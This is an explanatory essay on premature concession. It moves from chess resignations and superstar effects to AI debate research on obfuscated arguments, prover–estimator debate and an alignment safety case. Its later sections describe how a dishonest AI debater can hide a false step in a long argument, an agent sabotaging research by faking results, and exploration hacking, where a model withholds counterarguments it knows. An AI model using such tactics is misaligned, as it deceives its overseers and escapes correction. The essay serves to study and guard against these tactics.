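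Nakamura called it "the Carlsen effect". According to Speelman, Carlsen had missed the refutation too and was shocked when he turned on an engine after the game. Speelman adds that if Carlsen had seen the problem, he might have hesitated before moving the bishop, and Nakamura would have noticed the pause even online. But Carlsen's best chance would still have been to play the move quickly, because nothing else worked. So a fast, confident move is poor evidence that the player has seen everything.

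As in Kasparov's case, a top player assumed that a stronger one had calculated correctly. Since Carlsen is human, this makes it less likely that Kasparov's mistake depended on the strangeness of playing a machine. But Nakamura had only a few minutes on the clock, so he had less time to check, and he may just have thought he was about to lose his queen. His phrase suggests that Carlsen's reputation mattered, but it is unclear how much.

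The Washington Times names deference to a higher-ranked opponent as a typical cause of mistaken resignations, and gives an example from the 2003 European Team Championship. Geert van der Stricht, a Belgian international master, resigned to Viktor Korchnoi, who had twice challenged for the world title. Korchnoi had just moved a rook into Black's defences in what looked like a decisive attack, but van der Stricht could have captured a bishop with his knight and won. Korchnoi had also missed this capture when he chose the rook move over a slower one that would have kept his advantage. The newspaper suggests that van der Stricht was intimidated by Korchnoi's attacking reputation, but it quotes no explanation from him.

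### Cases with other causes

Many players resign mistakenly for reasons unrelated to their opponent's fame. In one of Winter's earliest examples, from Paris in 1846, an English amateur resigned to Lionel Kieseritzky with a winning move available. According to the magazine that published the game, the amateur, playing White, resigned hastily because he was annoyed at having missed a simpler win on the previous move.

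Winter also traces an opening position in which at least three players resigned after six moves, in 1922, 1938 and 1974. White's queen threatens immediate checkmate. Black seems to have no good defence, but can develop a knight to stop the mate, let White capture it, and castle. The *American Chess Bulletin*, which jokingly called the player who resigned in 1922 "over-courteous", gave a continuation in which Black then wins the piece back. In a game published in a 1948 book on Frank Marshall, one of the strongest players of the early twentieth century, an opponent named Whiting chose the knight move against him and drew. Marshall was playing several people at once, which helps to explain the result.

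In a London league game published in 1931, W.H. Watts resigned to J.A.J. Drewitt after a queen capture that gave check, when he could have won immediately. Drewitt declined the resignation, they played on, and Watts won. Playing on was a direct test of the concession, and it happened only because Drewitt, who stood to gain from the resignation, turned it down.

These cases cannot show how often players resign too early. Winter began his collection by asking for "little-known cases of resignation in a winning position", so readers had no reason to send in the far more numerous games in which the loser was right to resign. Famous players' games also get more analysis, so their mistakes are more likely to be found. The Kasparov and Nakamura cases do show that even great players make this mistake. Measuring the false-concession rate, the share of conceded disputes that the conceding side would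 have won or held, requires a sample of resigned games chosen before anyone knows which resignations were mistakes.

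## How people play when they believe the opponent is stronger

Online chess sites record both players' ratings and how each game ended, so their data can show whether people generally give up sooner against stronger opponents. Famous resignations like Kasparov's are too few to show this. Purohit and Srivastava (2026), in *A Metacognitive Appraisal of Quitting in Chess*, reported that players who were doing badly held out longer against stronger opponents, rather than resigning earlier as one might expect.

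### Quitting in online chess

The games were played on Lichess, a free chess website, in 2020, in a slow category that gives each player at least half an hour. Purohit and Srivastava counted a loss without checkmate as quitting. They left out draws, disconnections and losses on time, so the remaining cases should be resignations. They also dropped games in which the chess engine Stockfish found a forced mate within a few moves. The main analysis covers 218 players and 406,098 games.

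A survival analysis of chess games estimated the risk that a player resigns at a given move, provided that the player has not already resigned. The model controls for the player's own rating, Stockfish's evaluation of the last move, and how recently and how often the player had resigned before. It also accounts for differences in how prone people are to resigning. A larger rating difference between the two players went with a 23% lower risk of resigning. The reduction stayed between 23% and 27% with changes to the definition of resignation and a wider sample of nearly two million games. The claim about players who are doing badly rests on a much smaller effect, a further 3% reduction when the rating difference and the evaluation are combined.

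Purohit and Srivastava do not state which rating they subtracted from which, so it is unclear whether this result contradicts the obvious prediction that people resign more against stronger opponents. If they took the opponent's rating minus the player's, people resign less against stronger opponents. If they took the player's rating minus the opponent's, people resign more against stronger opponents, which would be unsurprising because people lose less often to weaker ones.

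Another of their results makes the second reading plausible. They found that a longer time since a player's last resignation, measured in seconds, went with a 7% lower risk of resigning. This means that a player who has just resigned is more likely to do it again, but the researchers conclude that a recent resignation protects against another. They may have read the rating difference backwards too. Their data and scripts are public, so someone could settle this quickly. Until then, the study is weak evidence in either direction.

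If people really do hold out longer against stronger players, rating points are unlikely to be the reason. Under the standard Elo system, a game changes a player's rating by

K(S − E),

where S is the result (1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw, 0 for a loss), E is the score expected from the two ratings, and K is a constant. Turning a loss into a draw raises S by 0.5, which is worth 0.5K against any opponent. Purohit and Srivastava suggest that players may carry on in order to learn from the opponent, or because resigning seems unsporting. Chess players do not agree about the etiquette, however. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, describe resignation as something a player does out of respect for the opponent. Purohit and Srivastava tried to ask the players themselves, but got no reports from them.

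The study also does not establish how many of the resignations were mistakes. Researchers could roughly estimate the false-concession rate from the same data by counting the resignations in positions that Stockfish scores as level or better for the player who resigned.

### Effort against a superior rival

People can also give in without resigning, by trying less hard. Economists expect some of this even from players who are not intimidated. In a simple contest model, two players compete for a prize worth 1, and each player's chance of winning is their share of the total effective effort. If they are equally able, each does best by putting in effort worth 0.25. If each unit of one player's effort is three times as effective, both put in only about 0.19, and the weaker player's chance of winning drops to one in four. The weaker player holds back because extra effort now adds less to their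 chance of winning. A debater might likewise spend less time looking for objections to a strong opponent's case, and then honestly report having found none.

The best-known evidence comes from golf, where the economist Jennifer Brown compared professionals' scores in tournaments with and without Tiger Woods, who dominated the sport in the early 2000s. According to the abstract of her working paper, reproduced in The Sports Economist's *The Superstar Effect*, higher-skilled golfers needed 0.8 more strokes per tournament when Woods took part, while weaker players' scores did not change. The effect grew when Woods was on a winning streak and vanished when he was in a slump. Brown found no sign that his rivals were taking more risks. PsyPost's *Tiger Woods superstar status hobbled the competition* puts the effect at nearly a full stroke in data from 1999 to 2010.

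Golf is a useful test because Tiger Woods could not interfere with anyone else's ball, and golfers face the same course whoever else has entered. In chess, a stronger opponent sets harder problems, so people would make more mistakes even if they didn't know who they were playing. If Woods's presence made other golfers play worse, it must have done so mainly through what they knew about him, or through distractions such as larger crowds.

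The existence of the effect is less certain. Babington, Goerg and Kitchens (2017), in *Do Tournaments with Superstars Encourage or Discourage Competition?*, repeated the analysis with their own data. Before adjustments, top golfers scored about six strokes worse in tournaments that Woods entered. Most of that gap disappeared after adjusting for factors such as the course and each player's usual score on it. Highly ranked players still scored about 1.2 strokes worse over a whole tournament, but this could easily be chance, since the standard error was 0.7 when calculated in Brown's way and 1.2 when allowing for conditions that affect everyone in a tournament, such as where the holes are cut. The evidence from first rounds was stronger, at 0.87 strokes with a standard error of 0.36, but the estimate shrank to 0.68 when they added tournaments that Brown had left out.

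Earlier critics had raised similar doubts. Connolly and Rendleman showed that Brown's result depended on which tournaments she included and how she calculated the errors. Guryan, Kroft and Notowidigdo used the tour's nearly random grouping of golfers and found that those who played alongside Woods did no worse, although any intimidation should have been most obvious there. Babington and colleagues looked for the effect in women's golf and in men's and women's alpine skiing, each of which had a dominant star, and found no reliable effect. They also found weak evidence that low-ranked skiers in the women's events did better against the star.

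### Chess superstars

Bilen and Matros (2023), in *The Queen's Gambit*, looked for the same effect in elite chess tournaments between 1962 and 2019. Their superstars were Bobby Fischer, Anatoly Karpov, Garry Kasparov, Magnus Carlsen and Hou Yifan, a four-time women's world champion. They used Stockfish to measure, in hundredths of a pawn, how much worse each move was than the best one available. To adjust for each position's difficulty, they trained a neural network on 25,000 other games to predict how large an error people would make there.

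Players lost on average 2.9 hundredths of a pawn more per move when they faced a superstar, in positions the network rated as equally difficult. Typical average losses in these tournaments ranged from about 17 to 25 hundredths per move. Players' chance of losing the game rose by 18 percentage points. The extra error was smallest against Carlsen, at 1.9 hundredths, and largest against Fischer and Hou, at about 4.4 and 4.5.

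Bilen and Matros attribute the errors to pressure and intimidation. That would follow if the network captured everything that makes a position difficult. But it learned from players with an average rating of about 2280, and most players in the recent elite tournaments were far stronger. Carlsen could choose positions that are difficult for a grandmaster in ways that such a network would miss, so part of the 2.9 may come from how well the superstars played.

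Their second comparison avoids this problem by using games between two other players in the same tournament as a superstar, where the superstar's moves could not matter. Across 13,067 such games, the superstar's presence had no clear effect on accuracy. For the top quarter of players, the estimate was 0.13 hundredths of a pawn, with a standard error of 0.27. The results varied by superstar, with the leading players doing about 5 hundredths worse when Hou took part and about 1.7 hundredths better when either Kasparov or Karpov did. Bilen and Matros think players are spurred on by a star who seems beatable and discouraged by one who seems unbeatable. This is possible, but the figures for Hou come from only four tournaments with her and six without.

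A story about the chess player Anatoly Karpov shows what intimidation can look like. In 1974, the former world champion Mikhail Tal walked into a playing hall in Moscow and saw Karpov strolling calmly across the stage while his opponent, Lev Polugayevsky, sat with his head in his hands. Tal assumed that Polugayevsky was in trouble. Then he looked at the board and saw that Polugayevsky had a clear material advantage. Tal wondered whether Karpov's confidence had made Polugayevsky nervous. That confidence had briefly misled Tal too, even though he was only watching, as a judge in a debate would be.

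### Competing with a robot

In *Monetary-Incentive Competition between Humans and Robots*, Kshirsagar, Dreyfuss and colleagues tested discouragement in a laboratory. Sixty people each did a monotonous task for ten rounds next to a robot doing the same task. The experimenters varied the robot's performance and the prize money. Each round ended with a lottery for the money, and a participant's chance of winning depended on how their performance compared with the robot's.

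People competing against a robot worked slightly less hard when it did better. They also rated themselves as less competent and tended to dislike the robot (Lefkowitz, 2019, *In competition, people get discouraged by competent robots*). The size of the prize made no detectable difference, although standard theory predicts that people work harder for more money.

Because the experimenters set the robot's performance, this is better evidence of cause and effect than the golf and chess data. It also shows that a machine can discourage people without interfering with what they are doing. The reason may have been money, though, since a faster robot lowered the participants' chances of winning any. In a later variation, people expected to earn more when the robot did better, and the discouragement shrank or possibly reversed. If feeling outclassed were the only cause, people would presumably have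 been discouraged in both versions.

This suggests that incentives in debate could matter as much as the opponent's reputation. A person competing against an AI for a prize they expect to lose may stop looking for flaws in its argument. They have less reason to stop if the prize is for finding a flaw, regardless of who wins the debate.

### Changing only the belief

In most of this research, the stronger opponent really was stronger. Maass, D'Ettole and Cadinu came closer to varying presumed strength alone in *Checkmate?* (2008). They had 42 man-woman pairs, matched for ability, play two games of chess over the internet. The women played about as well as the men when they did not know their opponent's sex. When the experimenters brought up the stereotype that men are better at chess, the women played much worse if they knew they were facing a man, but as well as he did if they had been falsely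 told that their opponent was a woman.

Since the men were no stronger than the women, the difference must have come from what the women believed. But the belief was about sex, so a woman might have played worse either because she expected a man to be stronger or because she worried about confirming the stereotype. With 42 pairs, the size of the effect is also uncertain, and worse play doesn't show that the women gave up.

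Studies of tournament records disagree about whether women play worse against men. Backus, Cubel and colleagues (2023) found in *Gender, competition, and performance* that women make more mistakes against men. Bilen and Matros mention a study by Smerdon and colleagues with the same result, and one by Stafford that found women do better against men of similar rating.

Premature concession would be easy to test directly on a chess website. Players could all receive the same difficult but defensible position and face the same program, with some told that their opponent is rated 1500 and others 2500. The difference in how often the two groups resign would measure the effect of presumed strength. A simpler approximation could use Allie, a chess model that Zhang and colleagues trained on 91 million human games. Allie takes both players' ratings as input and includes resignation among the moves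 it predicts. Researchers could give it the same game twice, changing only the opponent's rating, and compare the predicted probabilities that a human would resign. This would hold the position fixed, but it would only show how people's behaviour varies with their opponents' ratings in past games.

### Beating engines that are far stronger

Nobody now expects a human to beat a top chess engine from the normal starting position. In odds games, the engine starts with fewer pieces, so the human knows they have an advantage, but the engine will still calculate better for the rest of the game. A player who assumed the engine could escape from any losing position would waste the advantage.

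*Komodo 9 odds matches against GMs* (Gersenson, 2015) describes six games that the Czech grandmaster Petr Neuman played in August 2015 against Komodo, then the top-rated engine. Komodo started the first five games two pawns down. It sacrificed a knight in the first and escaped with a draw by repeated checks, and the second was also a draw. Neuman then won three endgames in a row by building a solid pawn structure and trading pieces. He accepted a smaller handicap for the sixth game, with Komodo playing Black and missing one pawn, and lost in 34 moves.

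Neuman scored four points out of five against Komodo at two-pawn odds, which was better than the ratings suggested he would do. Komodo's listed rating was 3300 and Neuman's was 2464, a gap of 836 points. Gersenson values two pawns at roughly 400 to 700 points, which would still leave Komodo the favourite by at least 136. One reason for the result may be that the handicap suited Neuman, because each exchange of pieces left Komodo fewer chances to outcalculate him. Five games are too few to say much about the ratings, but they show that a weaker player can hold an advantage against a much better calculator by steering the game towards positions that need less calculation.

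That September, a stronger player did worse: Sergei Movsesian, who had been in the world's top ten in 2009, lost to Komodo by 4½ to 1½. Komodo started four of the games without a pawn and the other two with a rook given up for a knight. Respect for an engine is often justified, even when it starts at a disadvantage.

In the board game Go, people have beaten superhuman programs without a handicap. Wang, Gleave and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it otherwise played poorly. It won mainly by getting KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones and then surrounding it. KataGo did not respond to the threat until it was too late to save the group. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur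 who worked on the research, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without computer help during play.

KataGo's reputation for strength was accurate in general but badly wrong for this kind of position. A computer search, rather than Pelrine's persistence, uncovered the weakness, so he knew what to aim for. A person arguing with an AI usually has no such guide, so these games are better evidence that strong systems have exploitable gaps than that people can find those gaps unaided.

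### Moves, reasons and the missing scoreboard

Go professionals learned little from a superior program while they could see only its moves. In *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, Shin, Kim and Kim (2020) studied 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals between 2014 and 2020. They used the program Leela Zero to estimate how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning compared with the program's choice. The average loss was about 3.5 percentage points.

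In March 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Professionals could study its games, but over the next year and a half the quality of their own moves hardly changed. In October 2017, Leela Zero became publicly available, followed by similar programs and teaching tools. These showed the estimated chance of winning in any position and how the program would answer any move a player tried. Professionals then began to improve markedly, mostly in the first 50 moves, with no visible gain between moves 51 and 140.

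Shin and colleagues conclude that people need to see an AI's reasoning, not just its actions. They also found that professionals who were doing military service and could not use the programs did not improve, which makes a general rise in standards an unlikely explanation. But this comparison does not separate the effect of seeing the reasoning from the effect of having far more material to practise with, since the new tools let professionals test as many positions as they liked. The improvement in the opening could also come partly from memorising good sequences.

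Leela Zero let professional Go players test their own ideas. A player who suspected that AlphaGo had made a mistake could only guess how it would have answered a different move, but could enter that move into Leela Zero and see its reply. Debaters who suspect a flaw in an AI's argument would similarly benefit from being able to raise objections and read the AI's replies before deciding whether to concede.

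Leela Zero displayed the same evaluations it used to choose its moves, and it gained nothing if the person studying them agreed. An AI debater, however, gives reasons in order to win, so its detailed answer to an objection may be more advocacy.

A game also has a result that does not depend on anyone's opinion. Arguing could not restore the pawns Komodo had lost when Neuman reached a winning endgame, and the stones Pelrine captured from KataGo counted in the final score. A spectator who was sure the program had a plan would have found out that it did not. In a debate, a person who plays on and makes a correct objection still has to convince the judge, who may also believe that the AI is stronger. The person can then lose despite being right, because the judge rules for the AI out of respect.

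A debater could also learn the wrong lesson from such a loss. Neuman drew twice before he found his method, and the three wins that followed confirmed that it worked. A debater who correctly resists an AI several times, but loses each time because the judge defers to it, would reasonably conclude that resisting is pointless. Protocols can prevent this by including some questions with known answers, so that debaters learn afterwards which of their objections were sound.

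## Honest debaters who cannot find the flaw

A debater can know an argument is wrong and still be unable to say where. In debates between people in 2019 and 2020, Barnes, Christiano and their colleagues found that a dishonest debater could often create this situation on purpose. The honest debater then has good reason to think no reply will work, even though their answer is right.

### The physics debates

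The debaters were team members and paid contractors, who stood in for highly capable AI systems. In each debate, one honestly defended the correct answer and the other defended a clearly worse one. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems. One is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

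Free-form debates failed even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them and could question the debaters. Online crowd workers had done worse because they rushed. *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano's December 2020 follow-up, describes a later screening test for judges. To pass, they had to get all five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong, which was meant to select careful judges who still needed the debate.

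The team changed the rules each time dishonest debaters found a way to avoid being pinned down. At first they dodged questions and steered away from their weak points, so the team made each round about a single disputed claim. Then they exploited ambiguous words. One argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. The displacement rises only if "iceberg" means the ice alone, but the conclusion follows only if the word includes the air too. The team therefore let debaters question a copy of their opponent that had not seen the later rounds. With human debaters, a teammate could play the copy.

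Another rule stopped debaters from raising the same point forever. A debater had to give up a small part of its score to choose where the debate went next, and the debate ended when neither side was willing to.

These rules did not help when the honest debater did not know which claim to dispute. Barnes had this problem while playing both sides of a debate about two pipes squirting water. She was confident that without friction the water must squirt equally far from both, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. For the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle, that faster-flowing fluid has lower pressure, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't find the mistake, and under the rules, an argument counted as correct if the opponent could not show a flaw in it.

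A judge might have found the perpetual motion argument more convincing anyway. But the team wanted judges to settle one small claim, because it doubted that people could weigh two large arguments in a field they did not understand.

Barnes and Christiano call an argument obfuscated when both debaters know its conclusion is wrong but neither knows which few of its many steps are false. As far as they could tell, they could build such an argument for every physics question they had studied. They published examples rather than win rates, and they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Their work is good evidence that the tactic exists, but it doesn't show how often the tactic beats a competent opponent or makes one give up.

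### One false step in a hundred

A liar can build such an argument without knowing where the false step is. Suppose a debater has to defend a false claim F. It picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". If A is true, the second assertion is false. If A is false, the first assertion is false, and the second counts as true in formal logic because its condition is false. Exactly one of the two is false, but someone who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which. The debater can split both assertions again the same way to get four, with one false, and seven rounds in total produce 128.

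Suppose a claim rests on 100 steps, one of them false, and the honest debater thinks each step is equally likely to be the false one. If it may challenge only one step, it will lose 99 times in 100. Under the earlier rule for when to continue, it should resign if a challenge costs more than a hundredth of what winning is worth, and the payment rule adds such a cost.

The judge also learns very little from a failed challenge. A judge who starts with a 50% chance that the argument contains one false step should lower it only to 49.7% after seeing one step hold up, and to 33% after 50. In training, the liar would be rewarded in 99 debates out of 100, and it would take 69 debates to have an even chance of catching it once.

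If an honest debater could win by saying "one of these steps is wrong, but I don't know which", a dishonest debater could use the same reply to defeat a long argument that is correct. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with a number too large for either debater to factor. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but doesn't find its factors. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factor below some value X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but couldn't reliably say which without being able to factor the number. The dishonest debater then replies that the proof behind the test also contains an error somewhere.

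Barnes and Christiano think a judge could probably see through this example, because the proof of the test is much easier to check than the claims about factors. They found the physics arguments harder to tell apart. They began writing out two honest arguments, which already had 20 to 30 steps with much of the argument still to come.

They also tried letting debaters state probabilities and scoring them on accuracy. Suppose each debater's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. The honest debater gives each step a 99% chance of being true, and the dishonest one gives it 99.99%. When the judge checks a true step, the honest debater scores about 0.01 less than its opponent, but when the judge checks the false step, it scores about 4.6 more. Over random checks, the honest debater scores about 0.04 more on average.

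This small advantage depends on one check in a hundred and on a judge who reliably recognises the false step. When the long argument is honest, the judge often has to be at least 99% confident in a single step to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

A debater who resigns here may have searched for the flaw and failed, without deferring to anyone. But it is easy to overestimate the opponent. Someone who can defend any of a hundred steps seems to have worked them all out, but may have no more idea than the honest debater which one is false. If Barnes had dropped the perpetual motion argument because she assumed that a stronger physicist had checked every step, she would have conceded too early, because she still had a good reason to keep the question open.

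### Checking every step

One remedy is to make the debater write out the whole argument, so that its opponent can check every step instead of guessing. Doubly-efficient debate, a protocol Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in 2023, uses this approach. In its basic form, one debater writes an argument in steps that a person could judge, the other points to a step it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

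If an AI needs T computing steps to solve a problem, the honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The amount of human judgement needed does not grow with T. The honest debater must be able to go through the whole argument and accurately predict what a person would say about each step. It doesn't have to look further ahead than its opponent, so the opponent's strength is no reason to resign.

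In one example, an AI reviews the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The AI leaves out one study and says there is a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in that study. If the opposing AI objects, human raters look at the study. The first AI wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 75%, and otherwise the objector wins. Small errors in many such estimates could add up, so this protocol works well only if the final answer is not too sensitive to them.

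The drawback is that somebody has to write out the whole argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI's own reasoning may be short while the version a person could check is too long for even the AI to produce. The debaters can then explore only part of the argument, and the dishonest one can again hide a false step in the rest.

### Giving odds instead of finding the flaw

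*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the debate short and changes who has to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. She earns a reward only if she gets the direction right, and its size depends on how far off Bob was.

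Here is a simplified, single-round version with the hundred steps. Bob says that exactly one step is false and that each is equally likely to be the one. Each step then has a 99% chance of being true, and the claim as a whole has none. Alice picks a step and says that 99% is too low. If the step is true, as it will be 99 times in 100, she gains 0.01. If it is false, she loses 0.99. Her average gain is

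0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

Alice can gain an advantage only if she knows better than Bob which steps are sound, and in an obfuscated argument she doesn't. Bob can win by stating his uncertainty accurately, so he never has to choose between making a hopeless challenge and resigning.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any prover there is an estimator whose probabilities the prover cannot, on average, tell from the truth. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, by a factor that includes q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims in a round. This term is 128 for two sub-claims and about 11 billion for ten, so the prover could not present a hundred steps at once and would have to nest them in smaller groups over several rounds. The proof also doesn't show how to build the estimator in practice, because the construction uses the correct answers, and it leaves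 open whether ordinary training would find one.

The protocol creates a new difficulty for an honest Alice. Suppose all hundred steps are true, but Bob gives each one 99% and says the claim is false. Alice can pick any step and correctly say his number is too low, but she earns only 0.01, so Bob can reject a true claim with almost no penalty.

To rule this out, the researchers assume stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim has at most an ε chance of error, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing. A claim that needs all hundred steps has a ρ of 100, so a 1% chance of error in each step can overturn it. In their contrasting example, two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that a majority do. Overturning that majority takes a 25% chance of error in each favourable study, so ρ is only 4.

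Stability matters only for getting true claims accepted, because Bob can beat a false argument without it. The protocol therefore protects a debater who can't find a flaw, but it disadvantages one whose argument is correct and fragile, such as a mathematical proof in which every line matters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and use prover–estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

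The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because of how it defined stability, according to the July 2026 version of the paper, which gives a corrected definition and proof.

### Admitting ignorance

Irving and colleagues allow a debater to plead ignorance instead of resigning, which offers another option when a debate is too short to settle the question. Suppose two AIs, Alice and Bob, debate who would win a board game, and the debate allows 100 moves. Alice says the game will go on too long to resolve. They then play it out, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that the debate could settle the question; otherwise, Alice has justified her plea.

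An honest debater facing the hundred-step argument could similarly say that one challenge isn't enough to settle the matter. The opponent would struggle to prove otherwise unless the judge checked every step. Neither the false answer nor the true one would then win. Barnes and colleagues listed forcing a draw as a possible strategy for dishonest debaters, and a system that can always get a draw by obfuscating has little reason to learn to be honest.

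Judges also have to avoid rewarding pleas of ignorance too easily, or debaters will learn to say that nothing can be known. Overseers would notice if this happened all the time. They would have more trouble noticing when a debater answers confidently but should have admitted ignorance, and its opponent cannot show that the confidence is unjustified.

### The safety case and the first tests

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, examines what debate would have to achieve before a developer could rely on it. The paper outlines a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The system here is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. The company trains the agent through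 debate and keeps training it during use.

The sketch was written with prover–estimator debate in mind, but it still assumes that obfuscated arguments are not a winning strategy. A developer would have to prove that the debate gives nearly the same answers as an infeasible process in which judges consider every branch of the argument. Buhl and colleagues had no evidence that stability would hold for the questions that matter, so they left that box in their diagram blank. They expect the protocol to return no answer when stability fails, which is safe but not useful. Overall, they judge that their argument "is not strong with current techniques".

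Buhl and colleagues also warn that a debater might know a good counterargument but never use it, so that training does not reinforce it and people do not learn of it. The judge would see an unanswered argument, just as if the debater had honestly failed to find the flaw. This is a form of exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying strategies that would earn it more reward. They suggest some ways to detect it, such as estimating how much better a model could do by exploring more, but say that they do not yet know how to rule it out.

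*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes the broader criticism that alignment researchers have mostly used safety cases to justify a system after developing it. Engineers in established safety-critical industries instead use them to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life. On that view, the gap in the safety case on stability should shape how developers design the system from the start.

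Early experiments with debate training have had mixed results. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou built what they describe as the first complete implementation of prover–estimator debate, using reinforcement learning to train language models on long reasoning tasks with checkable answers. Although they carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions, they still report misaligned incentives. This suggests that a proof about ideal play may not describe what trained models do.

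*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Google DeepMind, 2026) is more encouraging. The researchers trained language models on mathematics problems, with another language model as the judge. When they trained a single model to score well with the judge, its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked early and then fell. With debate, reward and accuracy rose together. If the models had learned to win with obfuscated arguments, accuracy should have suffered, so the tactic probably did not become dominant in these tasks. But a critic can often check a mathematical solution line by line, so it is less likely to face an argument whose flaw it cannot find.

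## AI debaters that give way to other AI systems

Language models sometimes drop a correct answer after reading that other models disagree. Most of the evidence comes from multi-agent discussion, in which several models answer a question, read one another's answers and may then revise their own. Unlike the two sides in a judged debate, these models gain nothing by winning and are free to change their position. A model that changes its answer may simply be following its prompt, so these experiments are only indirect evidence about debaters.

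Adding a judge to a discussion between AI models does not necessarily make them compete. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) studied sycophancy between AI agents, where one agent agrees with another to keep the peace at the expense of its task. They compared setups with and without a judge, but in both they told the models to use each other's solutions as "additional advice".

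They also measured "disagreement collapse", which is how often the system failed to end on the right answer when the models disagreed at first and at least one was right. For two copies of Qwen3-32B answering common-sense questions, the rate was 82% without a judge and 41% with one. The two figures count different things, so they don't show that a judge halves the problem. Without a judge, a pair that goes on disagreeing counts as a collapse, even if the correct model never gave way. That outcome cannot occur with a judge, because the judge has to pick an answer.

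### Counting changes in both directions

Giving way is not always a mistake. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, use two rates to separate the good changes from the bad:

harmful revision = P(final answer wrong | first answer right)

beneficial revision = P(final answer right | first answer wrong).

Models that change their answers at similar rates can differ in how often they abandon correct ones. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, ran discussions in panels of three copies of the same model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B revised their answers about equally often, but the Llama panels lost 8.5% of their correct majorities, compared with 2.2% for the Claude panels.

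Across 6,925 discussions, Li and his co-authors found 253 in which a correct majority turned into a wrong one. They then used 6,525 discussions to test what would have happened if every panel had kept its first majority answer. This would have prevented 251 changes from right to wrong, but also 804 from wrong to right. About 24% of these changes were therefore from right to wrong. This is the closest these experiments come to a false-concession rate, though it counts changes in a panel's majority rather than the individual models that gave in.

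Tak, Misu and colleagues (2026), in *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus*, compared models with people on a version of the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. The people had discussed the puzzle in small groups by text chat. Each AI group consisted of three copies of one model.

| Group | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right |
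|---|---|---|
| People | 19.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.7% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.0% | 54.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 51.1% | 27.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 12.2% | 39.3% |

The three Qwen models abandoned correct answers far more often than people did, while gpt-oss-20b did so less often. The tendency to give way therefore varies too much between models to describe with a single figure.

### Credentials and track records

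The experiments that come closest to testing the effect of presumed strength keep a peer's answer the same and change only how the prompt describes the peer. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) took questions that models had answered correctly alone, showed the models the answers of seven invented participants, and asked the questions again. All seven participants chose the same wrong option and gave no reasons. The models adopted that option 13.3% of the time.

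When the prompt described the seven as "safety-aligned" or "safety-audited", the rate rose to 23.5%. In that condition the model apparently held the credential too, so some of the rise may come from the model belonging to the same group as the seven. The rate was 19.6% when the prompt didn't mention whether the model held the credential. It fell to 6.2% when the prompt said that the seven lacked the credential.

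Adding a dissenter made the models conform more often. When one of the seven gave the right answer but lacked the credential, the models followed the credentialed majority 35.8% of the time. In Solomon Asch's experiments with people, by contrast, a single correct ally cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. A correct objection from a source with low standing may push a model further towards the wrong answer.

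The models gave weight to a safety credential, which is almost no evidence that someone can answer a science question, so the experiment does not measure deference to skill. Soffer and colleagues tested twelve open models from the Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2.5 families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and had them answer immediately. Asking the models to reason first halved their conformity to an unlabelled majority, to 6.7%, but the credential test did not include that condition.

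Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, came nearer to skill. Their models read an argument from one peer, described as either a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record "on questions like this". The researchers then measured how much the model preferred the peer's answer Y to its own earlier answer X:

m = log p(Y) − log p(X).

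Changing the peer's track record from poor to strong multiplied the ratio p(Y)/p(X) by about 1.8 in Qwen3.5-9B, 2.4 in Llama-3.1-8B and 6.7 in Gemma-4-E4B. Describing the peer as a professor instead of a member of the public multiplied it by only 1.1, 1.0 and 2.2 in the same three models. A professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description.

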